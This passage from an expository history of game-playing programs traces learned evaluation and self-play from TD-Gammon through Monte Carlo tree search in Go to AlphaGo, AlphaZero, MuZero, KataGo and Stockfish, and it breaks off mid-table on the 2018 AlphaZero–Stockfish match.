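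The dice make short matches an unreliable measure of skill. In the 1998 match, TD-Gammon lost 32 points in one game after a bad decision to double, and lost the whole match by 8. Its training had not covered doubling decisions, which the program made with a separate formula based on the network's estimates. A better test is a rollout, in which a computer plays the game out thousands of times from each candidate move, with different dice rolls. By this measure, TD-Gammon lost 0.050 points per game in 1998 through errors in moving the pieces, and Davis lost 0.183. In *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002), Tesauro concluded that the program with shallow search surpassed even the best human players.

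Learned evaluation overtook hand-written evaluation between 1989 and 1991. Neurogammon won its tournament in 1989, but BKG, the strongest hand-written program, did not compete. Robertie estimated that TD-Gammon 1.0 would lose 0.2 to 0.25 points per game to world-class players. This puts it ahead of BKG, though the estimate rests on a player's judgement and not on games between the two programs.

### How people changed their openings

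For about 30 years, nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", moving a single piece to a valuable point and risking a hit. The raw-board network already preferred to split its two rearmost pieces, so this preference did not depend on the hand-designed features. In 1992 Robertie published rollouts by TD-Gammon that favoured the split. A few top players tried it and did well in tournaments. By 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from tournaments, though some players later went back to it for a roll of 2-1.

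Kit Woolsey, one of the world's best players, analysed dozens of TD-Gammon's games and told Tesauro that its positional judgement was far better than his own. He thought people still had an advantage in technical positions that required exact calculation. Chess computers of the time, by contrast, calculated well but judged vague positions poorly.

### Why chess and Go took longer

TD-Gammon's success depended partly on the nature of backgammon. The dice lead to a wide variety of positions even when a program always plays the move it rates highest. In a game without dice, a program playing itself may reach only a narrow range of positions, a problem researchers had already found in checkers and Go. Backgammon games also end even when both sides play randomly, because pieces move backwards only when hit. In other games, random play could keep repeating the same positions, and the program might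 never get a result to learn from.

A position's value also changes more smoothly in backgammon than in chess. Moving one backgammon piece by one space usually changes the chance of winning only slightly. In chess, removing a single pawn can turn a winning sacrifice into a losing one, as in the position Friedel showed Botvinnik's team. Simple rules also work better in backgammon. Tesauro found that fixed values for pieces on each point, regardless of the rest of the board, were enough to beat typical human beginners. In chess and Go, a piece's value depends much more on the pieces around it.

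A backgammon program can also play well with inaccurate estimates. TD-Gammon's estimated chances were often off by about 10 percentage points, while the best move was often only one point better than the next. But the positions after two possible moves look alike, so the network made nearly the same error on both and still ranked them correctly. Tesauro gives an example in which the true chances of winning are 84.6% and 84.0%. A network that estimates them at 71.9% and 62.1% still picks the right move, while one that estimates 84.2% and 84.3% picks the wrong move despite its much smaller errors.

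Researchers tried the method in chess anyway. Sebastian Thrun's NeuroChess learned from games against GNU Chess, a free program, but beat it only occasionally. KnightCap, which Andrew Tridgell and Jonathan Baxter developed from about 1996, did better. It applied the temporal-difference rule to the position at the end of the best line its search found. Its rating on an internet chess server rose from about 1650 to about 2100 in roughly 300 games. However, people had designed its features and given it sensible values for the pieces, and its opponents provided the variety that dice provide in backgammon.

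In Go, one group got encouraging results on a small board by building the board's spatial structure into the network and letting it learn from competent players as well as from self-play. This worked far better than training an ordinary network by self-play alone.

Neural networks also took much longer to run than simple hand-written formulas. This mattered little in backgammon, where a program could play well by scoring about 20 positions per move, but a chess program that scored each position more slowly couldn't search as deeply. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, recalls that games researchers widely considered neural networks too slow and inaccurate until 2013. Self-taught networks reached the top in chess only with AlphaZero, 25 years after TD-Gammon.

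### Backgammon programs since

The approach spread quickly in backgammon. TD-Gammon inspired the commercial programs JellyFish in 1994 and Snowie in 1998, though IBM never sold it as a product. Neural networks are still the standard way to evaluate backgammon positions. GNU Backgammon, a widely used free program, combines them with hand-designed input features, shallow search and exact tables for the last stage of the game.

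Players also use these programs to run rollouts, which can improve even a weak program's choices. Tesauro and Galperin (1996), in *On-Line Policy Improvement Using Monte-Carlo Search*, tested rollouts with programs ranging from one that moved at random to TD-Gammon. Choosing moves by rollout substantially reduced every program's error rate, in some cases to a fifth or less of what it had been.

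## Random playouts in place of Go knowledge, 1970 to 2015

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a grid, normally 19 × 19. Stones never move, but a player removes a connected block of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. A group of stones that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is permanently safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. Much of the skill is in judging which groups will avoid capture.

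### Why the chess recipe failed

Deep alpha-beta search, the basis of strong chess programs, is much harder in Go. According to *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, a Go player has about 200 legal moves per turn, compared with 37 in chess, and a game lasts about 300 turns, compared with 57. Other estimates of the number of legal moves are closer to 250. Even with 200 moves per turn, four plies lead to 1.6 billion positions, compared with 1.9 million in chess.

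Evaluating positions was one of the main difficulties, and probably a bigger one than the number of moves. In *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom (2006) points out that chess methods also failed on the smaller 9 × 9 Go board, which has about as many legal moves as chess and fewer possible positions. A chess program can stop at a quiet position and count the pieces, but most Go positions are unsettled even when nobody can capture anything.

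Go also has no measure as useful as the piece count in chess. A player with more territory often has the worse position elsewhere, and a move's effect may not appear until 50 or 100 moves later. In *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go*, Gelly and Silver (2011) call simple measures such as material and mobility "next to worthless" in Go.

### Thirty years of Go knowledge

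Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in the late 1960s, as part of a dissertation on pattern recognition that he completed at the University of Wisconsin in 1970. The program treated the board much like a picture and computed features that preserved the layout of the stones. Zobrist's *Complex Preprocessing for Pattern Recognition* describes it as playing at a human level, which must have meant a beginner's level, since programs were still weak 20 years later. Another early thesis, *Heuristic Analysis of Large Trees as Generated in the Game of Go*, describes a program that searched only selected parts of the game tree.

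Later programs contained much more knowledge. Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud (2013), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go*, list the usual parts:

- A pattern library held several thousand local arrangements of stones, which people had entered by hand.
- Local searches worked out whether a player could capture a block or keep a group alive.
- An influence function estimated territory. Each stone spread influence to the points around it, and the program assigned an empty point to the side with more influence there.
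- Expert rules identified eyes and possible eyes, and an opening book stored standard corner sequences.

The Many Faces of Go took its candidate moves from patterns and used local alpha-beta searches to determine which groups would live. It then used the results to evaluate positions in a search of the whole board. GNU Go, a free program, used patterns and local searches to check goals such as capturing, connecting and making eyes, and estimated how much each legal move would help. Handtalk, by Chen Zhixing, added a search of the whole board as computers got faster.

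These programs searched a great deal, although Sutton describes Go researchers as trying to avoid search. They used hand-written knowledge to choose where to search and to score the positions they reached.

As amateur Go players improve, their ranks go down to 1 kyu and then up from 1 dan. Each rank is worth one handicap stone, an extra stone the weaker player places before the game starts. Every year the winner of the Ing Cup, a computer Go tournament, played three young people, often trainee professionals. Mark Boon's Goliath won with a 17-stone handicap in 1991, and Handtalk won with 11 stones in 1997. By the last Ing Cup in 2000, no program had won with nine stones, the largest handicap in regular use. On the KGS internet server, the best programs of this kind reached a weak amateur level, 5 kyu according to Gelly and Silver or 6 kyu according to *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*.

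### Judging a position by playing it out

Go programs could avoid the evaluation problem by using the rollouts that had improved backgammon programs. Go programmers usually call them playouts. Go has no dice to vary the games, so the program finishes each game by choosing moves for both sides more or less at random. The final position is easy to score. A secure group survives most random games and a weak one often dies, so the share of wins roughly shows who is ahead.

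Bernd Brügmann's program Gobble chose moves using random playouts in 1993, but it played at about 25 kyu, and few researchers followed it up for several years. Bruno Bouzy and Bernard Helmstetter later developed the first competitive programs based on playouts. The only Go knowledge in their basic method was a ban on playing inside one's own eyes, which made the random games end in a reasonable time.

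Playouts alone had two weaknesses. The first was that they required a lot of computation. In his slides *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone*, Coulom estimates that measuring a move's winning rate to within 0.01 takes about 10,000 playouts. Doing this for all 361 opening moves on a full-size board would take about 3.6 million.

The second weakness was that random opponents miss good replies, and more playouts could not fix this. Suppose White makes a threat and only one of Black's 50 possible replies stops it. Black, choosing at random, misses that reply 98% of the time, so the threat looks excellent even if any competent player would stop it.

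### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search deals with both weaknesses by using the results of earlier playouts to guide later ones. "Monte Carlo" is a general name for methods that estimate something by random sampling. The program stores a tree of positions and repeats four steps, usually thousands of times per move:

1. Select: starting from the current position, it follows the most promising moves through the stored tree.
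2. Expand: when it reaches a position that is not in the tree, it adds it.
3. Play out: from there it plays random moves for both sides until the game ends.
4. Update: it adds the result to the totals for every stored position it passed through.

In the example of White's threat, Black's one good reply soon has the best record, so the program selects it more and more often, and the threat's winning rate falls. When time runs out, the program typically plays the move it has tried most often.

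The best-known rule for the first step is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees", from Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006). They adapted it from the problem of a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines without wasting too much money on the others. The program selects the move with the largest

w/n + c√(ln N / n)

where n is the number of playouts that have used the move, w is how many of them the player to move has won, and N is the number of playouts for all moves from that position. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves the program has rarely tried. The constant c sets the balance between them.

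Suppose c is 0.5 and the program has run 150 playouts on three moves:

| Move | Wins / playouts | w/n | 0.5√(ln 150 / n) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 / 100 | 0.600 | 0.112 | 0.712 |
| B | 20 / 40 | 0.500 | 0.177 | 0.677 |
| C | 4 / 10 | 0.400 | 0.354 | 0.754 |

The program selects C, although C has the worst record, because ten playouts are too few to rule it out. If C loses the next playout, its total drops to 0.701 and the program goes back to A. If C wins, its total rises to 0.792 and the program selects it again.

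Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the chance of UCT choosing a wrong move approaches zero as the number of playouts grows. They tested UCT on artificial game trees and a sailing problem, but not on Go. In the artificial games, with B moves per position and a depth of D plies, UCT needed roughly B^(D/2) playouts to find the right move, which is about the same growth rate as alpha-beta search.

UCT is a form of selective search, an approach that had lost out in chess. But UCT chooses which moves to explore based on the results of its own search instead of hand-written rules, and it eventually returns to moves it has tried less often. Plaat recalls that games researchers were used to the principle that a search should try every move, so a method that deliberately skipped some shocked them.

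The method didn't suit every game. In chess, UCT did worse than a shallow minimax search even with a good evaluation function, according to *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012).

### The crossover in 2006 and 2007

Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search in his program Crazy Stone and presented it in Turin in May 2006. Unlike UCT, his selection rule gave each move playouts according to the estimated chance that it was better than the current favourite. Crazy Stone won an online tournament ahead of GNU Go, and it won the 9 × 9 gold medal at that year's Computer Olympiad.

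Coulom thought luck had played a large part in the online win, which took only six rounds. In longer tests on the 9 × 9 board, Crazy Stone won 61% of its games against Bouzy's playout program Indigo. Against GNU Go, which used about 22 seconds per game, Crazy Stone won only 25% when given four minutes per game and 36% when given 16 minutes.

MoGo, by Yizao Wang and Sylvain Gelly, was the first Go program to use UCT. *Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go* reports that it ranked first among 142 programs on a 9 × 9 server in August 2006. With some Go knowledge in its playouts, it won 80% of its games against GNU Go, which shows that general search had overtaken hand-built knowledge on the small board.

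In 2007 MoGo won the 19 × 19 gold medal at the Computer Olympiad with seven points from seven games, according to the Game AI Forum, and reached 2 kyu on KGS. Coulom had doubted that searching the whole board would be reasonable at that size. Programs using tree search then won every 19 × 19 Olympiad tournament through 2013. On the 9 × 9 server, GNU Go and The Many Faces of Go were rated about 1800 in 2006, and MoGo and Crazy Stone were rated about 2500 a year later. By the Elo formula, a 700-point lead gives an expected score of 98%.

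The new programs passed the older ones on both boards within about a year of Coulom's paper, though Gobble had used random playouts 13 years before it. The hand-built programs had lost to a search method that could work without any training, about ten years earlier than Sutton's account suggests.

Professionals were still much stronger on the full board and gave the programs handicap stones. Couëtoux and colleagues list these wins among others, leaving out the games that the programs lost:

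| Date | Program | Professional | Handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | MoGo | Kim Myungwan, 8 dan | 9 stones |
| December 2008 | Crazy Stone | Aoba Kaori, 4 dan | 7 stones |
| February 2009 | MoGo | Zhou Junxun, 9 dan | 7 stones |
| November 2010 | Zen | Aoba Kaori, 4 dan | 5 stones |
| March 2012 | Zen | Takemiya Masaki, 9 dan | 4 stones |
| March 2013 | Crazy Stone | Ishida Yoshio, 9 dan | 4 stones |

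*The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* puts Zen's handicap in its 2010 win at six stones. It dates the first 9 × 9 win over a professional to 2007, when MoGo beat Guo Juan in a fast game. Couëtoux and colleagues start instead with MoGo's win over Catalin Taranu in March 2008. In 2009 the program Fuego beat Zhou, a top professional, in an even 9 × 9 game. But programs were still not clearly better than people on small boards, and Zen lost six straight games to three professionals in November 2012.

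### The Go knowledge inside the new programs

With purely random playouts, MoGo won 41% of its games against GNU Go. Wang and Gelly raised this to 80% by giving the playouts a few simple rules. When the opponent's last move threatened to capture stones, the program saved them if it could. Otherwise it looked beside that last move for a move that matched a small hand-made pattern. If it found none, it looked for any capture, and if there was no capture either, it moved at random.

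Adding a little Go knowledge raised the program's score from 41% to 80% with the same number of playouts, a gain of about 300 Elo points. Giving the purely random version 60 seconds per move instead of five raised its score from 26% to 51.5%, a gain of about 190 points. The knowledge therefore improved play more than a 12-fold increase in computation did.

The patterns worked because they produced sensible replies to the last move. When MoGo applied them all over the board, its estimates got worse. Stronger play in the playouts did not always help either, because the two sides' mistakes need to roughly balance.

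Coulom's second version of Crazy Stone learned its patterns from the games of human experts. It counted each expert move as a win for the patterns at that point over the patterns at every other legal move, and used these wins to compute an Elo rating for each pattern. The program used the ratings of simple patterns to guide its playouts. It used a larger set of 17,000 patterns from these games to predict good moves, so that the search could start with a few likely ones and gradually consider more.

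MoGo also used a more general assumption, that a good move often stays good if a player makes it a little later. A method called RAVE credited a move with the results of all playouts in which the same player made it at any later point. Gelly and Silver found that, with 3,000 playouts per move, RAVE raised MoGo's score against GNU Go from 24% to between 50% and 60%. The best value of c in their tests with RAVE was zero, so the exploration term in the UCT formula no longer helped.

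They then tried giving each new position in the tree a starting estimate. Estimates learned from self-play raised the score from 60% to 69% and worked better than hand-made ones. But the version of MoGo released in 2007 used improved hand-made estimates.

The Japanese programmer Yoji Ojima built more sophisticated knowledge into the search of his program Zen, which was the first to hold a dan rank on the full board on KGS. Some older programs adopted the new method. The Many Faces of Go added tree search to its existing patterns and tactics and reached 2 dan, and the GNU Go manual describes playout patterns modelled on MoGo's.

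By 2013 every strong program used human expertise in both the tree and the playouts. Couëtoux and colleagues considered this expertise essential for competitive play, but they still called encoding it the main bottleneck, as it had been for the older programs. Mistakes in the knowledge now did less damage, however. A bad starting estimate wasted some playouts before the results corrected it, whereas in the older programs a wrong judgement about a group directly affected the choice of move.

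### The level before AlphaGo

At the end of 2013, Crazy Stone and Zen ranked as 6 dan amateurs, about four handicap stones behind top professionals. More computing power did not solve some of their remaining problems. One was the capturing race, in which two groups surround each other and the side that first fills all the empty points next to the enemy group wins. A person counts the points on each side, but the programs wasted playouts comparing the orders in which to fill them. Eight points can be filled in 40,320 orders, and the choice of order often makes no difference.

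The programs also had trouble with several fights at once, because a search of the whole board could not follow all of them deeply enough. They struggled too with moves whose consequences came much later, since these appeared only in the random part of the playout, where both sides blundered constantly.

In December 2015, the strongest Go programs still all used Monte Carlo tree search, according to *Convolutional Monte Carlo Rollouts in Go* (2015). Plaat writes that their play stayed around strong amateur level for years, and that experts expected grandmaster-level play to be at least ten years away.

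## Self-play with neural networks, from AlphaGo to AlphaZero

The forecast that professional-level Go was ten years away was already wrong by December 2015. In October of that year, AlphaGo, a program by Google's AI company DeepMind, had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. AlphaGo still used Monte Carlo tree search, but neural networks guided which moves it explored and helped to judge the resulting positions.

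### AlphaGo's mixture of human games and self-play

AlphaGo's policy network gives every legal move a probability. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, first trained it to predict strong players' moves in 160,000 games from the KGS server. The most accurate version predicted 57% of the moves in games it had not seen, compared with 44% for the best earlier system.

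The team then improved a copy of the network by self-play. The copy played about 1.3 million games against earlier versions of itself, and training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a tree search program ranked 2 dan amateur, although Pachi ran 100,000 playouts per move and the network did no search.

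A second network, the value network, estimates who will win from a given position. The team first trained it on every position from the human games. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised the games instead of learning to judge new positions. To prevent this, the team generated more than 30 million self-play games and trained the network on one position from each.

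AlphaGo also kept fast playouts, in which a simple formula chose the moves using small patterns of stones and a few hand-made features for common-sense Go rules. The program learned the formula's weights from human games. The formula predicted only 24% of expert moves, but it took 2 microseconds per move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network.

During a game, the search favoured moves to which the policy network gave a high probability. It scored each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a playout. The policy network trained only on human games guided the search better than the stronger self-play version. The team attributed this to people choosing a wide range of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on the single best one.

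The networks' inputs also contained some Go knowledge, such as how many stones a move would capture and whether a ladder, a chase that can run across the whole board, would succeed. When the team gave the policy network only the stones and how recently the players had placed them, its accuracy fell only from 55.4% to 54.7%. But AlphaGo with this network won only 34% of its games against the standard version, a rating difference of about 115 Elo points.

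### Results against programs and people

On a single computer, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. It also won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen after giving them four handicap stones. Silver and colleagues then removed parts of the program to measure what each one contributed:

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Full program on one computer | 2890 |
| Without the value network | 2416 |
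| Without playouts | 2177 |
| Without the policy network | 2077 |
| Crazy Stone, for comparison | 1929 |
| Policy network alone, without search | 1517 |

The playouts, which relied on hand-made features, added more to the full program's strength than the value network did. Even without the playouts, AlphaGo was stronger than every earlier program.

A larger version, running on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors (GPUs), played Fan Hui. It won all five formal games and three of five faster informal ones. No program had previously beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap.

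In Seoul in March 2016, an improved version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1. It had larger networks, and its value network had learned from fast games that the whole program played against itself. Plaat reports that AlphaGo also beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in a match in 2017.

Sutton credits these wins to search and self-play but leaves out the human games. AlphaGo's playouts and the policy network that guided its search both depended on those games, so the program that beat Lee combined search with human knowledge, as Deep Blue had. The main difference is that AlphaGo learned most of its human knowledge from game records, whereas people had written Deep Blue's by hand.

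### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

DeepMind's next program, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games, no hand-made Go features and no playouts. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, replaced the two networks with a single one that has two outputs. The first output, p, is a list of probabilities for the possible moves. The second, v, estimates the result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Training started with random weights and repeated four steps:

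1. Play: the program plays both sides of a game. Before each move it runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations, guided by the network.
2. Record: for each position, it stores the search's move probabilities, π. After the game, it adds the result z, which is +1 if the player to move in that position won and −1 if that player lost.
3. Train: gradient descent adjusts the weights to bring p closer to π and v closer to z.
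4. Test: the new network plays 400 games against the best network so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over as the player in step 1.

In each simulation, the program follows the moves with the largest

Q + k × P × √T / (1 + N)

where P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations that have tried it, and T is the total for all moves from that position. Q is the average of v over the positions those simulations reached, and the constant k sets the amount of exploration. When a simulation reaches a new position, the program runs the network once and uses v where older programs would have used a playout. UCT, the older selection rule, gave every untried move the same priority, but here the network decides which moves the search tries first.

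Suppose k is 1 and the program has run 100 simulations:

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 75 | 0.10 | 0.092 | 0.192 |
| B | 0.29 | 25 | 0.20 | 0.112 | 0.312 |
| C | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The program selects B because B has led to better positions, even though the network gave A a higher probability. The program has not tried C yet, but C's bonus grows with the total number of simulations, so the search will eventually try it.

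Now suppose that by the end of the search, 29% of the simulations have gone through A, 70% through B and 1% through C. In the first 30 moves of a game, these shares are π. After that, π gives all the probability to the move with the most simulations. Training minimises

(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in predicting the result. If v was 0.2 and the player won, it is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term measures how far the network's move probabilities are from the search's. To calculate it, the program multiplies each move's π by the logarithm of its p, adds the products and reverses the sign. In the example it is 1.02, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.65 if p matched π exactly. The last term is the sum of the squares of the network's weights, θ, multiplied by a small constant. It discourages large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise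 its training games.

### Why the program kept improving

The search usually finds better moves than the network suggests, because it looks ahead. Training teaches the network to suggest nearly the same moves without searching. The next search starts from these better suggestions and finds even better moves, which become the next training targets. Training v on the game results keeps its predictions tied to who actually wins.

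Search made a large difference even at the end of training. AlphaGo Zero's final rating was 5185 with search and 3055 when it simply played the network's most probable move.

TD-Gammon had also learned from self-play, but it learned only to evaluate positions, and the dice made its games varied. AlphaGo Zero varied its games by sampling each of the first 30 moves from the search probabilities π and by adding random noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of every search.

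Earlier researchers had warned that self-taught programs might keep cycling through the same strategies or forget what they had learned, but Silver and colleagues saw neither problem.

The program rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later favored variations that professionals had not known. It learned ladders late, although they are among the first things people learn about Go.

### How much the human knowledge mattered

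AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, the program was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours, it beat that version 100–0 under the time limits used in Seoul. AlphaGo Zero played on four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while the older program used 48.

The team also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted 54.3% of professional moves, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training. Tesauro had found the same in backgammon, where the network that imitated an expert more closely was the weaker player.

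In Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), the computer scientist Satinder Singh took the result as a sign that reinforcement learning can do much better than relying on human expertise. But the 100–0 score also came partly from a better network. In tests on identical training data, a newer design from image recognition added more than 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks added about 600 more.

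AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it used the same learning method and network design as AlphaGo Zero. Unlike Zero, it started from human games and kept the hand-made features and playouts. Master beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11 after a second training run, which lasted 40 days and used a larger network.

| Program | Human games and features | Hardware in play | Elo rating |
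|---|---|---|---|
| Version that beat Fan Hui | Yes | 176 GPUs | 3144 |
| Version that beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | 4 TPUs | 5185 |

Master was 1,119 points ahead of the version that beat Lee, and AlphaGo Zero was 327 points ahead of Master. Most of the progress after the Lee match therefore came from improvements that Master and AlphaGo Zero shared, and much less came from giving up human knowledge. Still, these results show that a Go program could be at least as strong without human games.

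### One algorithm for three games

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi. The new program, AlphaZero, took account of draws, which AlphaGo Zero had not. It also no longer used rotated and mirrored positions, because chess and shogi lack the symmetries of Go (pawns, for example, only move forward). The team dropped the 55% test and kept updating one network.

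AlphaZero trained separately for each game, with the same settings except for the amount of random noise, which the team adjusted to the typical number of legal moves. In Go, it took eight hours of training to pass the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee, and it later beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. In shogi, it passed the champion program Elmo in less than two hours, and then won 90 games against it, drew two and lost eight. In chess, it defeated Stockfish, a leading program.

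These training times were short because DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate the games. The full Go run took 34 hours, equivalent to about 19 years of computing time on a single chip.

AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out the position after each move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaced the rules in this part of the program with three learned functions. The first turns the board into a set of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a move and predicts the next hidden state and any points scored. The third predicts p and v from a hidden state. Together, they let MuZero search many moves ahead without working out the real positions.

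MuZero is trained only to predict moves, results and points accurately for five moves ahead, so its hidden states do not have to describe board positions. It matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also set a record for average performance on 57 Atari video games, which it learned from the images on the screen.

### What people still supplied

"Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" lists the knowledge of Go built into AlphaGo Zero. The program was given the rules, including the legal moves and how to score a finished game. Its network had the same grid layout as the board, and its training used the fact that a rotated or mirrored position has the same value. But it was not even barred from filling its own eyes, as all earlier Go programs had been.

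AlphaZero did not use the symmetries but kept the rules and the grid. It also used the typical length of a game to decide when to stop very long ones. MuZero looked ahead without using the rules, but it trained on real games, so something outside the program still had to apply the rules and report the winner.

People also chose the size and type of network, the number of simulations and the schedule for reducing the size of the training steps. The networks were convolutional, which suits Go because the rules are the same all over the board. None of these choices specifies which moves are good, and most of them apply to many games. They contain much less knowledge of Go than the several thousand patterns entered by hand in the Go programs of the 1990s.

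### What Go knowledge was still worth

Go knowledge could still save much computation. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, presented KataGo, which also started from random play and used no human games. It became stronger than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. This took about 1.4 GPU-years, about 50 times less than the 74 GPU-years used for ELF OpenGo.

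One of Wu's improvements was to train the network to predict the final score and the owner of every point on the board, as well as the winner. If a player loses because one corner group dies, a program that learns only from the result needs many games to learn what went wrong, but the ownership map shows at once which part of the board the network misjudged. Wu also gave the network some Go features, such as ladders and the number of empty points next to each block.

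Wu removed the improvements one at a time in runs of about two days. Without the ownership and score predictions, KataGo needed 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength. Without the Go features and two small Go-specific shortcuts, it needed 1.55 times as much. If the effects multiply, the Go-specific methods cut computation by a factor of about 2.6. Four general improvements, such as searching deeply on only some moves, cut it by a further factor of about 3.6. Together these account for a roughly ninefold saving. Wu thinks the short runs understate the true effect and attributes some of the remaining difference to engineering.

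A saving of 2.6 times equals a little under three years of Moore's law, so it fits Sutton's view that built-in knowledge helps in the short term. The saving did not remove the need for large-scale computation. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that later KataGo networks had used more than 15,000 GPU-days of training, about 30 times as much as the original. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) takes KataGo as its closest model for training a chess program efficiently, but cautions that the value of KataGo's methods depends on the game.

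### Losing to unusual strategies

Despite its strength, KataGo lost to a strategy that most amateurs could handle. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes a second program that learned to exploit KataGo's mistakes. This program led KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo evaluated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it.

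The attack worked even when KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move. A person also learned it and beat several Go programs. It probably works because programs rarely build such rings in self-play, so the network gets little training on them. If the network wrongly judges the ring to be safe in every position the search reaches, more search does not help much.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from these attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this defense by training the attacking program further. The retrained attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo, which used 4,096 simulations per move.

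In February 2024 the developer added positions from the new attacks to KataGo's training. Another attacker then led KataGo to build a larger ring and won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move. The win rates were lower than against the undefended program, so the extra training had helped, but mainly against shapes KataGo had already seen. The tests did not cover later versions, so they don't show how well the defences of 2025 and 2026 work.

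## Learned evaluation replaces hand-written evaluation in chess engines

By 2017, chess engines had been much stronger than any person for years, but the best ones still scored positions much as Deep Blue had, with features that people had written. Learned evaluation overtook hand-written evaluation between 2017 and 2020, more than 40 years after full-width search overtook selective search.

### Stockfish's evaluation around 2017

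Stockfish, a free engine developed by volunteers, won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a leading tournament for chess programs. According to Silver and colleagues, its evaluation was a weighted sum of hand-made features, the form Shannon had proposed in 1950. The features included each piece's middlegame and endgame values, its square and its mobility, as well as pawn structure and king safety. A code sample from the University of Vermont shows that the program calculated each term of the middlegame score for White, then subtracted the same term with the colours reversed.

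Programmers tested their ideas on Fishtest, a system that Gary Linscott wrote to run test games on volunteers' computers. It started in early 2013 and had 1,130 testers and 162 developers by June 2018, according to the Chessprogramming Wiki. To test a larger penalty for an exposed king, for example, a programmer could use Fishtest to compare the changed program with the current one over tens of thousands of games.

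Fishtest can also tune many weights at once. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* names the method as simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation. Fishtest shifts all the chosen weights by small random amounts, plays that version against one with the opposite shifts, and moves the weights towards the winner's.

Most proposed changes to Stockfish fail testing. For version 15, released after the switch to learned evaluation, the Stockfish team tried nearly 13,000 changes and kept 200. Volunteers' computers played roughly a billion test games in a year. The hand-written evaluation had been developed in a similar way, with people supplying ideas and using large amounts of computation to select among them, so it is a poor example of knowledge used in place of computation.

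Several programs had already learned their evaluations. Meep used hand-made features but learned their weights through self-play, starting from random values. It won 13 of 15 games against international masters. Giraffe, a neural network trained by self-play, reached a similar level, and DeepChess, trained on human games, played like a strong grandmaster. None could compete with the best engines, whose hand-written formulas were much faster to calculate.

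### AlphaZero's two matches

DeepMind announced in December 2017 that AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish 64–36. It won 28 games, 25 of them with White, and lost none.

In *AlphaZero Chess*, Doggers printed a response from Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors. Romstad objected that a fixed minute per move made Stockfish's time management useless, although its programmers had put much work into deciding when it should spend more time on a move. He added that the version was a year old and ran more parallel search threads than anyone had properly tested, with a hash table (or transposition table) too small for that many threads. He expected far more draws under normal conditions.

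DeepMind then ran a longer match, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in December 2018 in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. According to ChessBase, the new conditions addressed the complaints by giving Stockfish a processor core for each thread, a much larger hash table, and tables of perfect endgame play.

| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
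| AlphaZero's wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| Time limit | 1 minute per move | 3 hours each, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's hardware | 64 threads, 1 GB hash table | 44 cores, 32 GB hash table |
| AlphaZero's hardware | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs and 44 cores |
| Stockfish's positions per second | 70 million | 60 million |
| AlphaZero's positions per second | 80,000 | 60,000 |

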